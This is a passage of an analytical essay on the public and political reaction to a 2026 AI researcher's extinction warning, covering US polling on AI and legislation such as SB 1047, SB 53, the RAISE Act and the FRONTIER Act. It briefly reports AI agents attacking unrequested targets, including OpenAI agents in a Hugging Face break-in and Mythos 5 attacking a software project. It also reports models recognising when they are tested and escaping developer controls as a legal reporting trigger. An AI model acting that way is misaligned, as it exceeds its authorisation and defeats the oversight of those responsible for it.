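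*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure probably counts views, which can include the same person several times. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which came with a similar complaint, had reached about 6 million.

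The blog attributes this to the replies. The companies had not responded to earlier resignations, but this time Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

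The timing probably helped as well. Over the summer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and in July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. The Wall Street Journal also published an exclusive on Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, a gap paddo attributes to an ordinary press embargo. With so many causes, nobody can say how much of the audience came for the message itself.

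Dario Amodei responded four days later with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a disaster but far short of extinction.

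Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Coxon called Amodei's proposal "a substantial step" in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). They still differed on the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and hoped for agreements between companies and then between governments. Paddo complains that Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the danger and kept building AI.

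### What Coxon knew and what he guessed

CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon the day after the posts. The entertainment site TMZ summarised the conversation in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), which told readers that they didn't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "yet". Two days later the site published *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026). CBS News published its own interview, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), and highlighted his comparison of AI development to the film "Terminator".

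"Reveals" is an odd verb to use for a guess about human extinction. Gary Marcus complained more generally on 10 September that the media rarely separate what is true from what is speculative. He thought Coxon's statements included both, and that Coxon was in a position to speak to only some of them. Coxon's three years at OpenAI and Anthropic qualified him to report what people there commonly think, but did not make him an expert on how a machine could kill every human being. Marcus noted that Coxon had not explained how it would happen. But in the same article he defended Coxon against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and a baseless description of him as a Democratic operative.

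Coxon's interviews contain both first-hand observations and predictions. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that models knowing when someone is testing them was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also told ABC News that colleagues discussed the big risks around twice a week. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he predicted that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. The possible end of humanity within five years is a much more uncertain prediction.

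The replies from Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic fear extinction. Their fear is some evidence of the risk, because they work with systems that outsiders haven't seen. But Marcus is right that the replies confirmed only what insiders believe, which is easy to mistake for confirmation of the warning itself.

Even careful reporters were imprecise about details. ABC News called Coxon a former safety researcher, although he had worked on making models more capable. Huamani attributed the fear of extinction to "some working on AI development", whereas Coxon had written of "the people building AI", without the "some". Nolan likened Hubinger's ten-year estimate to AI researchers' median estimate of 10% for loss of control, which had no time limit.

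### How Americans felt before September

Coxon was speaking to a public that already disliked AI. Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked how Americans feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Equally concerned and excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
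| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

The big rise in concern came in the first half of 2023. ChatGPT was new, and the pause letter and the *Statement on AI Risk* appeared in the same months, so both the product and the doomers may have contributed. Concern then hardly moved for three years, even as a book about extinction became a bestseller. However, the poll question is about daily life, so someone who enjoys using a chatbot but fears superintelligence might not know how to answer it.

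On other questions, opinion of AI worsened shortly before the warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten respondents to the Gallup survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

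Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive one. In August, three weeks before Coxon resigned, Amodei was already answering critics who blamed him for the growing backlash against AI, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). The critics objected to his warnings about mass job losses and the centralisation of power.

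### The autumn polls

CBS News published the first of the three polls on 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about AI's contribution to science and concerned about jobs.

The most detailed results came on 30 September, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as its March release. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. About 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

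On 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presented a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly.

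### How the question changes the answer

Three earlier polls give context for these results. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes one for The Argument, an American magazine. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one by YouGov for The Economist. The third comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter and so had a stake in the result.

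| Poll | Date | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | US adults | An immediate pause until developers prove AI safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 US adults | "How concerned are you about AI" | 80% very or somewhat concerned |
| Economist/YouGov | May 2026 | Americans | The pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
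| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI will make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | AI acting on its own to harm people | Most worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October 2026 | US adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast |

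The 73% and 27% figures measure different attitudes to extinction. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Someone who puts the risk at 2% can sincerely say yes, and so can a typical AI researcher, whose estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%. The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, which most people would take to mean much more than 5%. Only the second question comes close to identifying doomers. Together, the results suggest that many Americans worry about extinction without expecting it.

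Support for a pause varies just as much. Nearly two-thirds backed one when the Future of Life Institute asked in 2025. In September 2026, after Coxon's warning, Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development. Only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. People who want AI companies to be more careful will often accept a pause if a pollster proposes one, but many prefer something milder when it is on the list, so these polls don't show that the warnings halved support for a pause.

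Offering a middle option has a similar effect. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while Gallup's figure for 2026 was under 40%. Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives and made them choose between harm and good. In earlier years, Gallup's survey also let people say that AI did equal amounts of both, and many chose that answer.

In September, 91% of Americans told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were important. That question hardly tested opinion, because few people would call guardrails unimportant, whatever they thought the guardrails were for. The 86% support for independent safety standards is more informative, because respondents were told that the standards might slow AI development.

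### Agreeing with a fear and naming it

People may agree with a worry when a pollster describes it, even if they had never thought of it themselves. AI researchers seldom named extinction when the London survey asked for their greatest worry. In the poll for The Argument, 27% of voters thought AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

Jain calculates that 25% of voters expect extinction but don't include AI in their top two priorities. Since 27% of all voters expect extinction, about 2% both expect it and give AI priority. They make up roughly a third of the 6% who give AI priority, so most of that 6% must have some other reason. The expectation of extinction is not much more common among them than among all voters, though rounding makes this comparison rough.

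The title of Jain's article says that these voters don't care, which may be unfair. A voter might expect extinction in a hundred years, or see nothing that Congress could do about it, and sensibly give priority to the price of food. But many probably don't believe extinction is likely the way Yudkowsky or Coxon does. It is easy to answer "likely" in a telephone or online poll, and the answer may be a way of saying that AI is bad.

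Quinnipiac's two polls may be an example of this. In March, 38% of Americans said they were very concerned about AI in general. In September, 38% said they were very concerned about its threat to human survival. If people distinguished between the two questions, fewer would probably be very concerned about extinction than about AI in general, which also covers jobs, fraud and much else. They may have been reporting the same general unease both times, though the match could also be a coincidence, or concern about extinction might have risen to the same level after Coxon's warning.

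The concerns people raise themselves tend to be about their own lives. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks traveling the interstate day and night. One interview can't establish what the country thinks, but this one fits the message tests in which job losses ranked first and extinction last.

### Did the warnings change minds?

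Ideally, a poll measuring the effect of Coxon's warning would ask the same question in the same way just before and just after it. Quinnipiac did roughly this when it asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times.

Each poll has some random error. Quinnipiac gives a margin of 3.3 percentage points for March, and if September's was similar, the margin for the difference between the two is

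√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points.

The true change was therefore probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. Together, the warnings and other events of those six months did not make Americans much more pessimistic about AI in their own lives.

That doesn't rule out a large effect on fear of extinction. Someone who became convinced in September that AI would kill them in 2031 might still expect it to be useful until then. The 73% figure would be better evidence, but Quinnipiac did not report an equivalent one in March, so nobody can tell whether it rose.

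Comparing results from different pollsters is even less reliable. YouGov found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and AP-NORC found 64% in the autumn. The two organisations find participants and word questions differently, which is a more likely explanation for the lower figure than the year's most widely seen extinction warning making people calmer.

Even a clear rise on a repeated poll question would not show that Coxon had caused it, because the summer's hacking incidents, Amodei's essay and an election campaign with arguments about data centres all reached the public at around the same time. Experiments can separate these influences because they randomly assign what people read. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did raise people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. The September coverage therefore plausibly had some effect,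 but the national polls cannot measure how large it was.

The same argument also doesn't alarm everyone equally. In 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A Pew survey of 25 countries that year put the share in South Korea at 16%. A misaligned superintelligence would be as deadly in South Korea as in the United States, and South Koreans can read the same warnings, so the difference must have more to do with how people expect AI to affect their work and their country, and how far they trust those in charge of it.

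### Distrust of AI's makers

On this evidence, perhaps a quarter of American voters accept the doomers' prediction when asked about it, and very few of those treat it as a priority. A quarter is still a remarkably large share for an idea that began on a mailing list. Most Americans instead think AI is moving too fast, expect it to eliminate jobs, and fear the people who will use it more than they fear the AI itself.

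Amodei's answers sometimes fit that majority view better than Coxon's posts do. When CBS asked him whether AI could really kill us all in the near future, he talked about people trying to use AI to develop biological weapons, according to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese report on the interview. That is an existential danger of a kind, but it comes from people misusing AI.

On policy, the public stands between the two camps. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted to slow down and 30% wanted to stop, so 77% wanted less haste, as doomers do. But most of that 77% chose slowing down, which is Amodei's remedy. The option to stop applied only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares demand an indefinite halt. None of these questions mentions future generations, so the polls don't show whether the public shares the longtermists' reasons for caution.

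Democrats and Republicans both worry about AI, but Democrats worry more. In March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about it. Ortutay and Sanders report that by the autumn, members of both parties thought development was too fast, few Americans thought either party handled AI better, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it.

Distrust of AI companies makes it hard to predict how the public will react to the next warning. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no faith in the industry's leaders, who now include some of the most prominent people calling for a slowdown. Someone who distrusts Amodei may dismiss his essay as advertising, as Seymour does, or may decide that if even he says the technology is moving too fast, the truth is probably worse.

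## The policy critics and the legislative record

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but that doesn't settle what a law should require. Policy critics say that laws inspired by doomerism lack evidence, neglect the AI people already use, and either protect big companies or hold back useful technology. Some add that the doomers' campaign speeds up the technology they fear. Lawmakers in Brussels, California, New York and Washington have since taken up AI legislation, and these complaints can be checked against their record.

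### How much evidence a rule needs

*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, says that officials normally justify a rule by comparing its effects with what would happen without it, giving less weight to later or uncertain effects. CEPS accuses longtermists of setting the discount rate at zero and planning only for the worst case. It argues that they overlook climate change, pandemics and conflict driven by disinformation, as well as how AI might help address these threats.

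CEPS doesn't demand that an AI cause a catastrophe before anyone regulates it, and a rule against extinction could pass its test. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now, and a rule would cut that chance to 0.99%. The rule would save 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation. Discounting at 3% a year reduces this to

800,000/1.03¹⁰ ≈ 595,000 lives.

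If the catastrophe were 200 years away, the same method would reduce the figure to about 2,200. Discounting therefore weakens arguments about the distant future much more than warnings about the next decade. CEPS places extinction "in the very far future", so its criticism applies to longtermism but largely not to doomerism.

The calculation still depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, points out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion.

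The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) compares this to an emergency room, which tests many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a heart attack would be far worse than an unnecessary test. Criminal courts do the reverse, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones.

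Price and Connelly suggest using commercial aviation as a guide to what level of risk to the whole species is acceptable. With about three serious accidents a year and 100,000 flights a day, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight, which they treat as a crude upper limit. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI, 0.4%, is 40,000 times higher.

Like AI Impacts, Price says that officials have to rely on such rough estimates. Critics might reply that his principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster. He answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny and that, unlike with alien invasions, leading scientists in the field are among those making the claims.

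Price was writing mainly about what journals and other institutions can responsibly dismiss. Applied to governments, his principle supports investigation much more than drastic action. An emergency room gives a patient with chest pain a quick heart test, not open-heart surgery. A duty to publish safety tests is a similarly small burden and is useful even if the danger turns out to be small, whereas a worldwide ban is closer to the surgery.

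### The AI people already use

AlgorithmWatch objects to how much attention long-term risks get. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that people who treat human-level AI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. It also argues that expected-value calculations favour harms that are easy to count, such as deaths, over violations of dignity or justice. Loi and his colleagues say longtermists neglect the risk that human rights abuses will weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against an existential threat.

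They also think extinction is a convenient worry for companies, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. As an example of influence, Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the movement had access, but not that Heinrich neglected present harms because of it.

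The best reply is that the same developers, and often the same models, are responsible for both kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave developers and governments primary responsibility for most risks. It warns that action by the businesses and people who use AI would come too late, or be too small, to prevent the most severe harms. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more if nothing changed. But the study counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, so much of what they fear is worse than a biased hiring tool but less severe than human extinction.

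Rules for developers can therefore govern current systems, such as Mythos 5, which was already on the market when it attacked a stranger's software project. But such rules do nothing for someone who loses a job because of a simple scoring program, which is far too small to count as advanced AI. Protecting that person requires a different kind of law, so it matters whether legislatures still pass such laws.

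### Lost benefits and protected giants

In *The AI Future*, an essay on the libertarian Cato Institute's website, Frazier (2026) criticises both doomers and utopians. He complains that legislators spent their time on extreme scenarios while schools, courts and licensing boards needed help adjusting to AI. He wants pilot programmes, laws with expiry dates and politicians willing to admit that a policy failed.

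Trial and error, like the resilience approach Narayanan and Kapoor propose, works only for failures that people survive. It would work better if companies had to report their failures.

Leading the Future makes a harsher complaint. It is a network of super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) summarises its backers' view that AI will bring abundance, while regulation helps China and entrenches the companies already on top. Regulation could entrench those companies because compliance costs can take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If obeying a law costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million.

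Lawmakers can avoid most of this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The complaint also sounds odd coming from this network. Gage reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. OpenAI is one of the large companies that regulation would supposedly protect. The theory fits Anthropic better, since Anthropic has campaigned for regulation and would help shape the rules.

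### Warnings that work as advertisements

Doomers may have helped create the companies they fear. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in Palladium magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) notes that Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leading rationalists whether their warnings might speed up AI research. He says both thought it entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

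He expects the same thing to happen in Washington. He argues that if campaigners convince the American government that AI is all-powerful, the government will develop it for military purposes, as it has with other powerful technologies. He also doubts that delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are becoming less competent and might handle the arrival of a superintelligence worse in 2032 than in 2027.

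This history, like Gebru and Torres's argument about ideology, doesn't show that nobody else would have built advanced AI. Neural networks were winning image-recognition contests by 2012, and Google bought Hinton's start-up the following year. The military prediction is also too strong. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop offensive biological weapons, although the government had spent decades on it. Delay also gives safety researchers more time, even if politicians learn nothing.

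Recent events give Landau-Taylor some support. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a federal body called the Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October. The body commissioned a study of AI risks and asked Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's technology chief in 2025, to set up incident reporting. Military officials are involved, but in this case they are monitoring AI. The laws that safety campaigners have won so far also require reports and plans, and none starts a military programme.

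### Four laws compared

| Law | What it requires on catastrophic risk | What it requires on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, in force since August 2024 | Makers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | Bans on practices such as social scoring; rules for AI in hiring, credit, education and policing; labels on deepfakes |
| **California's SB 1047**, vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plans, a way to shut models down, outside audits, incident reports and no release at an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Very little |
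| **California's SB 53**, signed in September 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Very little |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, signed in December 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours and a new oversight office | Very little |

The European law is the only one of the four to deal seriously with both kinds of harm. CEPS was glad that the draft did not mention extinction. However, the preamble to the final text lists discrimination and disinformation among the risks of the most powerful systems, along with loss of human control and self-copying models, two dangers behind the warnings of extinction. Bengio later chaired one of the groups that wrote the detailed code of practice for those systems.

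Groups that usually disagree also took the same side in lobbying on the European law. The Future of Life Institute, Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and other AI ethicists all wanted it to cover general-purpose models. Digital rights groups campaigned for the bans and for checks on how AI affects fundamental rights. OpenAI lobbied to soften the rules for general-purpose models, and in late 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with self-regulation.

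In New York, technology trade groups opposed the RAISE Act while safety campaigners supported it. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it after lawmakers accepted changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

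Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to prevent it. After release, it would have had to undergo yearly audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. California's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

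OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared it would hurt universities and developers who share their models freely. Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted many of them, dropping a planned state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

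Opponents called SB 1047 a doomers' bill, while supporters mostly used the word to deny that it described them. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic writing on existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also call the bill's framing alarmist. They object to its concern with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and cite critics who say such bills steer American policy towards speculative threats. But a legislator could support every duty in the bill without expecting extinction, because its thresholds concerned mass casualties and expensive cyberattacks, which people could cause using an AI that follows instructions.

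Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that concentrating on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he accepted something like Price's principle but rejected this application of it. He may also have had unstated reasons, since some of the state's most powerful companies wanted a veto.

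Newsom asked Li and other experts for advice. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which kept the transparency rules but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the restriction on release. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 and may miss some useful warnings. SB 1047 would probably have required a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because it covered models that acted on their own in ways that made a critical harm more likely. SB 53 mostly requires a report after someone has died or been injured, or when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify, so waiting for clearer evidence of harm before requiring a report can leave officials with less information.

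### Did one kind of rule displace the other?

Fear of catastrophe does not appear to have crowded out ordinary AI regulation in California. Newsom's office counted 17 other AI bills that he signed in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, on subjects such as election deepfakes and digital copies of performers. Two weeks after he signed SB 53, he signed a law on companion chatbots. That autumn he vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots and another on automated decisions by employers, but he objected to how broadly they were written. In New York, a law on companion chatbots took effect a few weeks before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

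The critics have a somewhat better case in Europe. The rules for the most powerful models began to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for AI in areas such as hiring and credit, which had been due in August 2026. But its reasons were late technical standards and the burden on business, neither of which depends on a fear of superintelligence.

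Other officials can act while legislators argue about catastrophe. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon's warning, over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

These cases don't support the simple claim that talk of extinction displaced laws on present harms, but they also can't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. California might have passed 25 bills on present harms instead of 17, or only ten. The success of SB 53 is just as hard to explain. Wiener may have won because he spoke less about catastrophe, because the bill demanded less, or because SB 1047 had made a milder law look reasonable. AI had also improved in the meantime. Two bills from the same senator, sent to the same governor, are too few to separate these explanations.

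### Congress and Anthropic's draft

The clearest threat of displacement came from Congress. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft combined twice-yearly audits of leading AI companies with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also objected, saying the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

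In July, Obernolte introduced the part on advanced AI separately as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would impose duties that increase with the size of the developer, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

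On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains when the bill would let the government block a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

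In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) collects the safety advocates' objections to the bill. Outside evaluators would need no licence, so Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that a court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of releasing it.

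In Price's terms, the draft works like a criminal court, putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the launch, when the size of the danger calls for the approach of an emergency room. The word "imminent" could also exclude Dario Amodei's own September warning about a swarm of AI agents, since a judge might reasonably decide that 6 to 12 months was too far off.

Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. But the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, replied that a federal system that replaces state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. Frazier would presumably agree, though he distrusts doomers.

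Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft bill's language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants, partly because ideas such as Amodei's on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Even if that is true, the episode gives critics of regulatory capture their best recent example, because a company that warns of catastrophe wrote a bill that would make it hard for the government to stop the company's own models.

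Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both would leave child-safety laws in place, and Anthropic's draft would also preserve civil-rights laws. If either passed in that form, it would mainly override other laws on catastrophic risk.

### The November midterms

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Gage counts $72.3 million from AI-focused super PACs, of which $27.9 million came from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of $79 million from a different tracker. Much of the money for stronger rules also came from the industry, since Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind Public First, the main safety network.

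The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The industry network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, its largest outlay on a competitive race, and she lost in November. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". Party affiliation explains most of the night's results, though some observers treated them as a triumph for safety campaigners. This table covers the 13 general-election candidates whom Gage names for the two networks.

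| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been correct in 12 of the 13 races, compared with eight for predicting that the safety network's candidates would win and the industry's would lose. In one Florida district, the industry's Democrat beat the safety network's Republican. The table leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

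Wiener, one of Public First's winners, took Pelosi's former San Francisco seat. His victory shows that writing SB 1047 did not end his career, but the district would have elected a Democrat in any year.

Two other groups, which campaign against the AI industry's political power, could claim that all 11 of their targets lost. But both groups had targeted the same Ohio senator, so the 11 targets were only ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

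The votes on data centres are better evidence of what people wanted, because no candidate's party was on the ballot. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two, so someone angry about electricity bills could have given that answer. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local contests.

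He still expects the new Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, one that would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. This forecast is hopeful, because Democrats would need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

Local votes on data centres could slow AI sooner than the laws that doomers helped to write. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If so, local opposition may also delay superintelligence more than any of those laws.
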